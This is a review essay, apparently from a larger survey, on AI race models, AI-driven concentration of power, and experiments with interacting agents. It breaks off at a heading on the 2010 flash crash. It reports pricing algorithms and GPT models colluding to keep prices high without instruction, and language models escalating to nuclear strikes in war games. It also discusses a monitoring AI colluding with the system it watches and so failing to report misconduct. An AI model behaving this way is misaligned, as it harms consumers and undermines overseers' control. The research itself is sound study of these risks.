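Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a small model that other researchers have kept extending. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

- Chance gives each team a capability c, between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
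- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

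Suppose two teams compete with e = 1 and μ = 2. The leader has a capability of 1.5, the follower has 1.2, and both know it. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 1.0. The follower could beat that with a safety level just under 0.2, and it would rather have a nearly 20% chance of success than lose. So the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3, where the follower has nothing to gain because it could only catch up by dropping every precaution and making disaster certain. The leader then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

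If each team knows only its own capability, the leader can't tell how close its rival is. Its best choice is then a safety level of half its capability, or 0.75, and the chance of disaster falls to 25%.

Knowledge can also help, because a leader that knew the follower's capability was only 0.4 could take every precaution and still win. But close races are common enough in this example that openness does more harm than good on average. The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

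| Enmity and maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that knows nothing has to assume an even chance of winning. Giving up a little safety would make it slightly more likely to win but would make any victory more dangerous. With five teams, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so the extra danger matters less to it, and the chance of disaster in the top left cell would rise from zero to 60%.

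### How decisive is a small lead?

In that model the best score always wins. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made winning a matter of probability. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52.5% of the time if m is 1 and about 65% of the time if m is 6. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model.

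This changes the conclusion about openness. When luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting corners, even if it can see that its rival is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In the case they plotted, private knowledge became safer at m = 6.

They illustrate the result with the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles. In 1961, when it had 40, it discovered that the Soviet Union had only four. Better information might have calmed that race, but the launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, gave the Americans accurate information about a close rival, and they sped up. These cases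 make the theory more plausible but don't really test it, since nobody can measure how decisive either race was.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines a race that unfolds over time, in which states can wait until they understand a technology better. They find that the danger comes from a bitter rival that is behind but still capable, because it can win only by taking risks. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that has caught up can be careful, so a close race isn't always the most dangerous.

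They also describe how safety research can increase the danger. Suppose a weapon has a 40% chance of causing a global disaster, so no state would use it. If researchers cut the risk to 20%, a state that is losing the race may decide to deploy it, which raises the danger from zero to 20%. Cutting the risk further, to 2%, would remove most of that added danger.

### When rivals might slow down

The newest models are about whether competitors could restrain themselves. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow AI development so that safety work can catch up. Within weeks, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) had modelled when profit-seeking firms would do this without a government telling them to.

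Two firms can develop AI at any speed from zero to one, while safety research advances at a fixed speed between those limits. A disaster becomes possible only when at least one firm gets ahead of safety research. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

Suppose two firms' profits would each grow by 20% a year if both raced, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed. If both firms kept pace with safety research, their profits would grow by 10% a year. When the risk of disaster is the same at any distance ahead of safety, two level firms do better by both pacing than by both racing only if that risk exceeds 10% a year, the growth they give up. At a risk of 5% a year, no equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study keeps both firms pacing permanently. Most people would consider a 5% annual chance of catastrophe insane, but the firms in the model count only their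 own lost profits. At somewhat higher risks, either racing or pacing can be stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other, and at still higher risks only pacing is stable.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build up a lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the truce more tempting. The model therefore supports requiring AI companies to disclose their unreleased models, while Armstrong and colleagues' model weighs against it. In their model, teams choose only once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much to cut back on safety. Firms that keep watching each other can also use it to enforce a truce. This newer assumption seems closer to the situation of AI companies, which release models every few months, at least until one of them believes it is near the end of the race.

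Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competing firms sometimes deploy AI too early because they want an advantage, and sometimes too late because they want a rival to discover the problems first. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once there are more than a critical number of firms, they all race towards AGI, even though they expect to be worse off if anyone reaches it. Splitting the same resources among more firms raises both the overall speed of development and the chance that AGI proves catastrophic.

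Whether a country gains by racing depends heavily on how bad it is to come second. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, so W is the loss from coming second. Racing lowers safety from 1 to 0.85. If that means a 15% chance of a disaster that leaves every country with 0, a country sure to win by racing would expect 0.85. If two evenly matched countries both hold back, each expects 1 − W/2. Self-interest therefore favours a moratorium if W is less than 0.3. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which leaders think coming second would be infinitely bad and rationally remove safeguards to go faster.

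Some American officials talk as if W were very large. Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is almost exactly the trade-off between c and s, and an official who believes the risks of moving slowly are greater will cut corners whether or not he is right about China.

Many of these models assume that making AI safer slows its development, which is open to doubt. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new AI models has also given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. He is probably right about faults that customers notice, but a company gains less from preventing a disaster that its customers can't see coming.

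### Where the race models come from

| Work | Authors' institutions or field | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied threats to humanity | Technical report, then the journal *AI and Society* |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Mainly AI governance and political science | Website of the Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Economics and political science at UCLA, Oxford's school of government, Uber | *Journal of Conflict Resolution* |
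| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Chicago's school of public policy, Vanderbilt | NBER working paper |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Economics at MIT and Columbia | Working paper |

Of these outlets, only the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* is an established political science journal. In its article on technology races, Emery-Xu and colleagues generalise the model from the Future of Humanity Institute and say that scholars of international relations had largely neglected such races. People who cite this literature to show that political science already covers AI races are therefore citing, in good part, an idea that the AI safety community developed first. The border between the fields is also not very clear, since Trager, a political scientist, co-wrote two of the five works, one of them for an AI governance group.

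The models cover structural risk well. They explain how competition leads careful people to take risks that none of them would choose alone, and they can represent a disaster of any size. But like Jones's model of growth and extinction, they reduce the disaster to a single probability, so they can't help anyone decide which precautions to take.

### What carries over from the study of war

The literature on war and arms control is much larger, and AI safety researchers wrote little of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that international relations scholars have focused overwhelmingly on "narrow" AI, which works only in specific domains. It identifies three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a rival might win, the race might start a war, and humans might lose control of the AI. The first two are familiar from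 earlier arms races.

The political scientist James Fearon's 1995 theory of war applies to AI races with hardly any changes. It explains why a country might attack a rival that is about to become stronger, even though war harms both. Suppose two countries each hold 50 units of territory and influence. Each would have an even chance of winning a war today but would lose 10 units in the fighting, so each would expect to end up with 40 and prefers peace. Then one learns that the other will soon have AI that would let it take 90 of the 100 units. The rising country can promise to keep sharing equally, but nothing would force it to keep its word. Its rival can fight now and expect 40, or wait and be left with 10. The rival has the same reason to attack even if its fear of superintelligence is mistaken.

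Other ideas apply only partly to AI. Inspectors can count missiles but not AI capability, and Rendall and colleagues warn that two countries might each expect to win a war because they measure that capability differently. It is also unsettled whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. Some analysts worry that it could find submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence work. But Fearon, one of the discipline's leading theorists, has argued that countermeasures would thwart even a superintelligence. Critics who say that political scientists have ignored this extreme case ought to acknowledge his work.

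Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear powers share civilian nuclear technology with countries that agree not to build nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager (2022) studied whether leaders in a technology race could make a similar bargain with those behind them. A bargain over AI would need a new assumption, because civilian reactors are distinct from weapons, but the same AI model may help both a laboratory designing medicines and an army.

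Past arms races are also a limited guide to how likely war is. According to the review by Emery-Xu and colleagues, early studies linked rapid arming to war, but later ones found no such link for brief bursts of arming or for nuclear build-ups. Those studies mostly concern states building more of the weapons they already have. A race for a new technology can be dangerous even without a war, because the technology itself may cause a disaster.

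Loss of control has no real precedent in this literature. In nearly all theories of international relations, the winner of a contest for power is human. Rendall and colleagues call an analysis of an AI race "drastically incomplete" if it ignores the possibility that the AI itself wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that haste also makes gradual disempowerment more likely. A government that fears falling behind has a reason to hand more decisions to AI and less time to find out how much control it has given up.

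### Why rulers share power

A ruler who needs people's money, labour or military service has to offer something in return, because taxpayers can resist, workers can strike and soldiers can desert. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explained the spread of voting rights in nineteenth-century Europe this way, arguing that elites gave up some power to avoid revolution.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues developed a more general theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). A leader stays in office by keeping the support of a coalition, and the size of the coalition determines how she spends. If she has a million dollars and depends on 100 generals and officials, she can give each of them $10,000, and few public projects would be worth that much to them. If she depends on a million voters, she can give each of them only a dollar, so a clinic worth $5 to each voter is a far better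 way to stay in power. In this theory she provides public services out of self-interest, and would stop if her coalition shrank.

A government that sells oil can pay its soldiers without taxing its citizens, so it has less reason to bargain with them. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy across many countries. He suggested several reasons, including low taxes, generous patronage and well-funded security forces. This is part of what scholars call the "resource curse".

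The finding is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil, and it remained one. It seems safe to conclude only that resource money helps rulers who already face few checks. That is less alarming for established democracies than people who apply the theory to AI tend to assume.

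### From oil to AI

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine explicitly compare income from AI to income from oil in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. They argue that if AI does most of the work, governments and companies will get their income from AI and lose their reason to invest in people, as oil states did. This could happen without malice. A minister may cut spending on schools simply because educated workers no longer bring in much revenue.

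The most thorough academic version is *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), an essay by the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho in his department's discussion series. It has no formal model. Carvalho accepts that the outcome he describes is a "tail risk", meaning unlikely but very bad.

He argues that, in an AI race, governments that fear China will exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, then finance and guard them. With cheap capital and light regulation, the companies can buy up energy suppliers and chip manufacturers. They can also raise prices once other firms have dismissed their staff and can't manage without AI. As workers' income tax disappears, the state has to negotiate with the AI sector for revenue, which gives the sector a say over what the government funds.

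Carvalho thinks that even without a monopoly, wealthy families could stop needing other people, which would be a deeper change. Today they have to hire workers and sell things to others. He imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow the family's food and look after its house. The family no longer sells cars, pays wages or makes transactions that a government can tax. Even feudal lords needed peasants, a steward, a blacksmith and a clerk. Carvalho expects that owners who need nobody might leave everyone else to destitution "or worse".

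Citizens could still protest, but he thinks AI would weaken that defence too. He cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the technology reduced further unrest. This is the best evidence in his argument, although it comes from a state that already had few checks on its power.

Carvalho's paper passes all three tests of coverage for the concentration of power. He names the risk, explains how lost economic value becomes lost political influence, and follows the process to the possible extermination of most people. The paper covers gradual disempowerment only partly, because he deliberately sets aside the loss of human control over AI. In his worst case a small human elite still gives the orders, while Kulveit and colleagues worry that the elite would lose control too.

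### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Oil states still need engineers to run the wells, officials to run the ministries and, above all, soldiers who will obey. Scholars of coups and democratic decline usually assume that a would-be dictator has to win over such people or persuade them to stand aside. As 80,000 Hours points out, even the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. If AI could replace soldiers and officials, the resource curse would be worse than anything described in research on oil states, because the ruler would no longer need even a small coalition.

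Before that point, AI may give its owners less freedom than oil does. A ruler can sell crude oil to foreigners from a fenced-off port. An AI company needs chips, and Carvalho notes that in early 2025 one Taiwanese company made 92% of the most advanced ones, using machines that only one Dutch company produces. It also needs customers with money. These suppliers and customers could make demands while they are still needed. The theory therefore suggests that citizens should secure their rights early, though it can't be used to predict how long they have.

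Ownership of AI may also be more dispersed. 80,000 Hours thinks many companies might reach the frontier, and that AI could make direct democracy easier by collecting people's preferences. Carvalho discusses the same possibility using the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that matched leading American systems at a lower cost. He writes that the leading companies would lose much of their power to coerce others if small organisations could run AGI on their own computers. But profits might still go to a few firms that sell AI applications, and governments might restrict access for security reasons.

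Cheap access would not necessarily give people much to bargain with, either. If everyone can run the same model, nobody will make concessions to get a particular person's copy. Workers have had influence because others needed their labour and they could withhold it. Dispersed ownership would protect citizens better if it covered things that remain scarce, such as land, energy and data centres.

Carvalho's remedies come mostly from existing scholarship. He wants competition authorities to limit how much of the economy a company controls, as well as protect consumers from high prices. He also suggests choosing some legislators by lottery, and wants countries other than the United States to build their own AI systems. Political scientists and lawyers know a good deal about all three. New work is needed on whether such institutions would survive once the people who benefit from them were no longer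 useful to the people who could abolish them. Scholars have written a great deal about democratic decline in general, but most have no reason to study that question.

### If AI is a normal technology

Perhaps none of this new work is necessary. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI may prove as important as electricity and spread just as gradually. A laboratory can invent something in a year, but hospitals, courts and factories take decades to reorganise around it, and the rules are strictest where mistakes would be most dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge and to spend more of their work supervising AI.

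The strongest version of this view allows that models may keep improving quickly. If organisations changed slowly, unions, courts, regulators and voters would still have time to respond, and researchers could rely on what they know about monopoly, labour bargaining and arms control. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson took a similar view in *Power and Progress* (2023), where they expected AI to lower many people's wages without causing mass unemployment. Narayanan and Kapoor add that treating AI as a uniquely dangerous weapon could do harm, because restricting it to a few licensed companies would concentrate the power that people fear.

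Critics first dispute the pace. Rendall and colleagues think AI's large role in AI engineering may already be an early stage of self-reinforcing progress. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. That reply is convincing for hospitals but less so for armies, because a government can order its forces to adopt AI quickly. A few laboratories can also race each other without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt AI.

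Carvalho writes that there is "nothing normal about the impact of prior waves of automation". The industrial revolution brought upheaval and the threat of socialist revolution, and countries survived it by extending the vote and building welfare states. On his account, elites accepted those reforms because they needed workers and feared them. Anyone who expects institutions to adapt to AI as they adapted to steam is relying on workers having the same leverage, which AI might remove.

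This doesn't refute the normal-technology view. If people keep supervising AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, they will also keep some of the bargaining power that comes with being needed, and existing theories will probably be adequate. But a supervisor who approves whatever the AI recommends is easy to replace, so whether existing political science is sufficient depends heavily on how much supervisors actually check those recommendations.

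## Experiments with interacting AI agents

Theories about advanced AI depend on many assumptions about how AI systems would interact. Researchers can now test some of these assumptions using existing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Economists and computer scientists have had agents compete in simulated markets, and scholars of war have put them in charge of fictional nuclear powers.

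### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the possible failures of groups of agents according to the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate.

- **Miscoordination.** Agents share a goal but get in each other's way, like two self-driving cars that swerve in the same direction to avoid a crash.
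- **Conflict.** Agents with different goals fail to cooperate, for instance when they bargain for rival countries and the talks collapse.
- **Collusion.** Agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when two shops' pricing programs keep prices high.

They also describe seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Agents may hold private information, or be unable to make promises that others trust. Competition and training may favour agents with undesirable traits. Agents that keep adapting to one another can set off feedback loops, and small changes in a network of agents can alter how the whole group behaves. A group may acquire abilities or goals that none of its members has, and attackers have new ways to exploit it.

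Most of the 44 authors are computer scientists or work for AI companies and AI safety groups. The exceptions include Gillian Hadfield, who trained in law and economics, and the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. The authors call multi-agent risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied", partly because groups of advanced agents were still rare and nobody had solved the problems of single agents. But they cite an experiment by four economists as evidence that agents can collude.

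### How pricing programs learn to punish

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market in which two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, the firms simultaneously choose one of 15 prices. If each firm maximized its profit given the other's current price, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price in this market. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

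A program sets each firm's price by Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices that the two firms could have charged in the previous period (15 × 15 = 225) and a column for each price it could charge now. Each of the 3,375 cells holds an estimate of all the profit that would follow from that choice, with each period's profit counting for 5% less than the one before. After every period, the program corrects the cell it has just used:

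new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best estimate in the new situation).

The learning rate, α, is 0.15 in the main example. The programs choose at random at first and experiment less over time. They can't communicate, and nobody tells them to collude.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the "profit gain":

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

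The profit gain is 0% if the firms compete fully and 100% if they act as one monopolist. It ranged from 70% to 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning settings and was 85% in the main example. In a market with 100 potential buyers, each firm would earn about 22 per period at the competitive price and 34 under monopoly, so a gain of 85% means each firm earns about 32. The gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

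To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one to cut its price for a single period. Suppose both have settled on 1.78, a common outcome, and the first program drops to 1.58. Under their demand formula, its profit rises from 32 to about 35 in that period, while its rival's falls to 21. In the next period, the rival cuts its own price to about 1.55, the first program charges about the same, and each earns only 25. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. The first program has gained 3 once, then lost 7 in the next period and smaller amounts after that. Such price cuts were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

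### Collusion or bad learning?

High prices alone don't prove collusion. A program might charge too much because it never learned that undercutting its rivals would raise its profit. In an earlier experiment by the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, programs with no memory of past actions restricted output even more than programs with a memory. A program without a memory can't punish a rival for its past actions, so those programs had probably learned badly. The difference matters in practice because a firm would soon replace software that kept missing easy profits.

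Calvano and colleagues give good evidence that their own programs did not charge high prices by mistake. When they removed the programs' memory, the profit gain fell to little more than the coarse list of prices would produce alone. When they made the programs give much less weight to future profits, it fell to 16%. If the high prices had been a mistake, neither change should have reduced the gain this way. In the main example, both programs had found a best response to each other in about half of the sessions, and on average a program lost only 0.2% by not playing one. After a small forced price cut, both programs cut their prices further, which fits punishment but not a drift back to normal prices.

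It is less clear that firms would use such programs. At mid-range settings, learning took 850,000 periods on average, or about eight years if prices changed every five minutes. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with unfamiliar rivals, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, though it recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

Other learning methods also give different results. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them in all 28 pairings, in a market where the cheaper firm wins every customer. Of the 21 pairings without a method called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price after ten million periods. Two UCB programs together stayed close to the highest price allowed. This looks more like bad learning than collusion, because UCB learns only from its own profits and so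 can't respond directly to a rival's price cut. The type of market doesn't seem to explain the contrast with Q-learning, because Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain above 77% when the two firms' products were identical.

### Language models that set prices

A firm can use a language model without first training it for years. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for each firm in essentially the same market. In each period, the model received its costs, a record of the last 100 periods and its own earlier notes. It then wrote new notes and chose a price. Each run lasted 300 periods, and the models could communicate only through their prices. Fish and colleagues did not tell them that the competitor was a computer.

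Both versions of the instructions made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that the model should not "take actions which undermine profitability", and the second added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Neither mentioned collusion. Over 21 runs with each version, both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to clearly higher prices. Some of those were above even the monopoly price, and total profits came close to a monopolist's.

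In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profitability. The table compares the averages over the last 50 periods.

| Who sets the prices | Average price | Above the competitive price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully competitive firms | 1.47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4, reminded that undercutting sells more | 1.69 | 15% | 55% |
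| GPT-5.2, told not to undermine profitability | 1.79 | 22% | 43% |
| One monopolist | 1.92 | 31% | 100% |

Fish and colleagues describe the GPT-5.2 price as about halfway to the monopoly price. That fits the median price of 1.72, but the average price is about 70% of the way there.

The models' notes affect their prices, and a concern about price wars is part of the reason the prices are high. Fish and colleagues went back to early points in the runs, replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. It then set prices about 0.04 higher on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount.

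It is more doubtful that this is collusion in the economists' strict sense. When a rival cut its price by 0.10, a model with the profitability instructions cut its own by only about 0.01 in the next period, a much weaker punishment than that of the Q-learning programs. When Fish and colleagues paired the two versions, the model reminded about undercutting charged less than its rival and earned more. The rival did charge less than it would have against a copy of itself, so undercutting had some cost. Prices above the monopoly level are another reason for doubt, because a cartel would earn less by charging them.

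Another test supports the same conclusion. Firms that care less about the future should find collusion harder to sustain, because the threat of a later price war worries them less. Yet telling GPT-4 that early profits were better than late ones barely changed the average price, from 1.689 to 1.685.

Fish and colleagues have evidence that GPT-4 is not simply bad at setting prices. With no competitor, it earned 99% of the highest possible profit in nearly every period after the first hundred. But setting prices is easier when no rival reacts. The models probably have a general tendency to avoid price wars, which happens to be profitable when both firms use them. Customers pay the higher price whether it comes from this tendency or from a strategy the models worked out for themselves, but the tendency may be easier to remove.

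### When the same model competes or doesn't

Bichler and colleagues also tested language models, and found that whether prices stay high can depend on how a firm connects the model to its market. In one arrangement, the model receives the raw record of both firms' prices and sets a new price every period. Two such agents kept prices high even when the cheaper firm won every customer. In another, the model receives a summary of how profitable its own past prices were, and every 25 periods it chooses how often to use each price. Two agents of this type moved towards the competitive price.

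When Bichler and colleagues mixed different arrangements, one agent sometimes held its price high while the other learned to stay just below it. The first agent then lowered its price for a while to win back customers, or returned to the highest price allowed. Both prices could stay above cost without ever settling, so an inspector looking for two firms with the same fixed price would miss this pattern.

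This is some of the best evidence for the critics' complaint about model-level testing. An auditor who examined only the model and its instructions could approve a product that raises prices in one shop and lowers them in another. Asking the model wouldn't help either, since ChatGPT answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers.

Existing knowledge about cartels should be useful here. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models that choose how much to produce, cites Idowu and colleagues' list of remedies already used against human cartels. These remedies include fines, leniency for members who confess, audits and changes to market design. Some will need adapting, since an AI agent that a regulator bans might return under a new identity.

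### A simulated nuclear crisis

Scholars of war have studied conflict between agents in a similar way. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games between the models, with 329 turns in total.

On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. There were 30 possible actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides acted at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action had changed knew that it was an accident.

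No model gave in or withdrew, even under severe pressure, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance, and the models occasionally launched all-out nuclear attacks. Claude won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2 but lost all three that had a deadline. A safety test that used only one kind of scenario could therefore give a very misleading picture of either model.

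No people played these games, so it is hard to say how much worse the models were than people would have been. Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues, including several political scientists, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. But each pair of models in Payne's tournament played only six games. Every game also had a winner, so a model may have treated compromise as defeat.

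The larger problem is that governments are exploring AI mainly for analysis and advice. A model that launches missiles in a game might give a president bad advice, but the game does not show whether the president would follow it. An experiment in which officials faced the same crisis with and without an AI adviser would be more informative. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the testing of models to the spread of nuclear weapons and to arms control, so researchers are at least studying more than the decision to attack.

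### How far to trust the simulations

Other researchers have built simulated markets with more varied agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) presents an open-source market in which assistants acting for shoppers deal with agents acting for businesses. The market was built partly to test whether fake credentials, persuasion or hidden instructions can distort what people buy.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) uses a simpler economy with three goods. Each agent can produce one good at a cost of 1 per unit but benefits only from the other two, which are worth 3 per unit to it. If two agents with complementary needs swap a unit each, each gains 2. If they don't trade, they gain nothing, and a fifth of their stock spoils before the next round. Each agent is instructed to maximise only its own benefit and ignore the health of the market. The experiment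 compares a market without special rules to markets with arrangements such as mediation. This setup is closer to systemic risk than a pricing game, because a whole economy of agents can do badly even though trade would help everyone.

But results from such simulations can look more reliable than they are. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) examined a simulated market in which protective rules appeared to work very well. Much of the benefit depended on the software around the model, and sellers' profits did not steadily rise or fall as their incentives changed. When scripted sellers replaced the language models, the rules made the market better off overall only if sellers had a particular way to destroy value. Otherwise, the rules might only transfer money between buyers and sellers, or make the market worse off. A policymaker who adopted the rules because of the first result could have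 done harm.

### From an overcharge to a catastrophe

The pricing experiments easily pass the topic and mechanism tests for collusion. Calvano and colleagues' explanation of how two programs keep prices high is more precise than any explanation of a multi-agent failure in most writing on AI safety. But these experiments measure a conventional harm, overcharging. Payne's games include a catastrophe, so they pass the third test in a limited sense, but the catastrophe happens inside a game and follows from decisions that governments may never hand to a model.

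A bigger overcharge would not by itself make an economy collapse, because a failure would have to spread. Suppose each agent that fails causes r others to fail, on average. If r is below 1, one initial failure leads to about 1/(1 − r) failures in total, which is two if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or above, a failure can spread until there are no more agents to affect. A pricing experiment with two firms can't measure r for a whole economy. Researchers would have to connect many agents that depend on one another, make a few fail, and count how many others fail as a result.

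The risk also depends on whether the agents fail together. If 100 hospitals use unrelated scheduling agents, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day, all 100 will almost never fail on the same day. If every hospital uses the same model and the fault is in the model, the chance that all 100 fail together could be close to 1%. Hammond and colleagues include such correlated failures among the dangers of networks, and an experiment could measure them by comparing groups of identical agents with mixed groups.

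Researchers have begun to study how failures spread between AI agents. Hammond and colleagues include a case study on falsehoods and bias spreading through networks of AI systems, and they cite a 2024 experiment by Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari on malicious instructions that pass from one language-model agent to another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists cascading failures as a separate multi-agent risk and argues that tests of single agents can't predict them. This work concerns contagion within groups of agents, which is much smaller in scale than harm from which a society can't recover.

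Irreversibility is the hardest part to test, because an experimenter can always restart a simulation. Calvano and colleagues did find a mild form of persistence: in 92% of sessions, their programs returned to the same high prices whatever prices they started from, so one firm's price cut would not have restored competition for long. But a regulator could have switched the programs off. In a test closer to gradual disempowerment, AI agents would run a simulated company or city for a while, and then people would take over without them. If people did worse the longer the agents had been in charge, that would support one step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, though not the claim that the loss would be permanent.

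The work on collusion could also matter more directly for catastrophic risk. Some proposals for controlling advanced AI use one system to monitor another, and Hammond and colleagues warn that the two might collude. The UK AI Security Institute's theory agenda includes the same problem. If a monitor and the system it watches met repeatedly, they might learn to protect each other much as the pricing programs learned to keep prices high. Researchers could test this with a repeated game in which the monitor chooses whether to report misconduct, instead of choosing a price, and measure how often it fails to report.

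## Evidence from live markets and financial regulators

Pricing programs learned to keep prices high in simulated markets, but a simulation can't show whether customers of real firms would pay more. German petrol stations provide some evidence on that. Computer programs have traded with one another in financial markets for decades, so those markets provide evidence about a larger danger. Long before economists had any reason to think about AI agents, they were studying how one institution's losses bring down others. If any field already covers systemic AI risk, it is probably financial economics.

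### Petrol stations that stopped competing

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how it affected competition. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they looked for sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as how many times a day it changed them. If several of these measures shifted within about four weeks, they treated the station as an adopter. Most of the shifts came at about the time the software went on general sale, which is consistent with stations adopting it.

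Simply comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead. An owner might install the software because a rival has opened nearby, and researchers would then mistake the rival's effect on profits for the software's. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. Headquarters decides for many stations at once, so its decision should depend little on conditions near any one station. But it might coincide with other changes across the brand, such as a new pricing policy, and the method can't fully separate their effects from the software's.

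Margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, rose only at stations that had local competitors. In places with two stations, margins stayed the same if one station adopted the software and rose if both did. In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues estimated that rise at 28%. If a station's margin had been 8 cents a litre, the increase would add about €1.10 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

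The pattern is more informative than the size of the increase. If the software simply helped owners match prices to demand, stations without competitors and stations that adopted alone should have gained too. The result is consistent with programs that compete less when they face each other, as in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, say only that the software "may have softened competition".

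That caution is reasonable, because they could not look inside the programs. The software at two stations might have learned to punish price cuts, or both stations might have bought it from the same supplier, which designed it to keep prices high. The harm is conventional in both cases, but a competition authority would need to know which had happened, since a single supplier could raise prices in many towns at once.

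### The flash crash of May 2010

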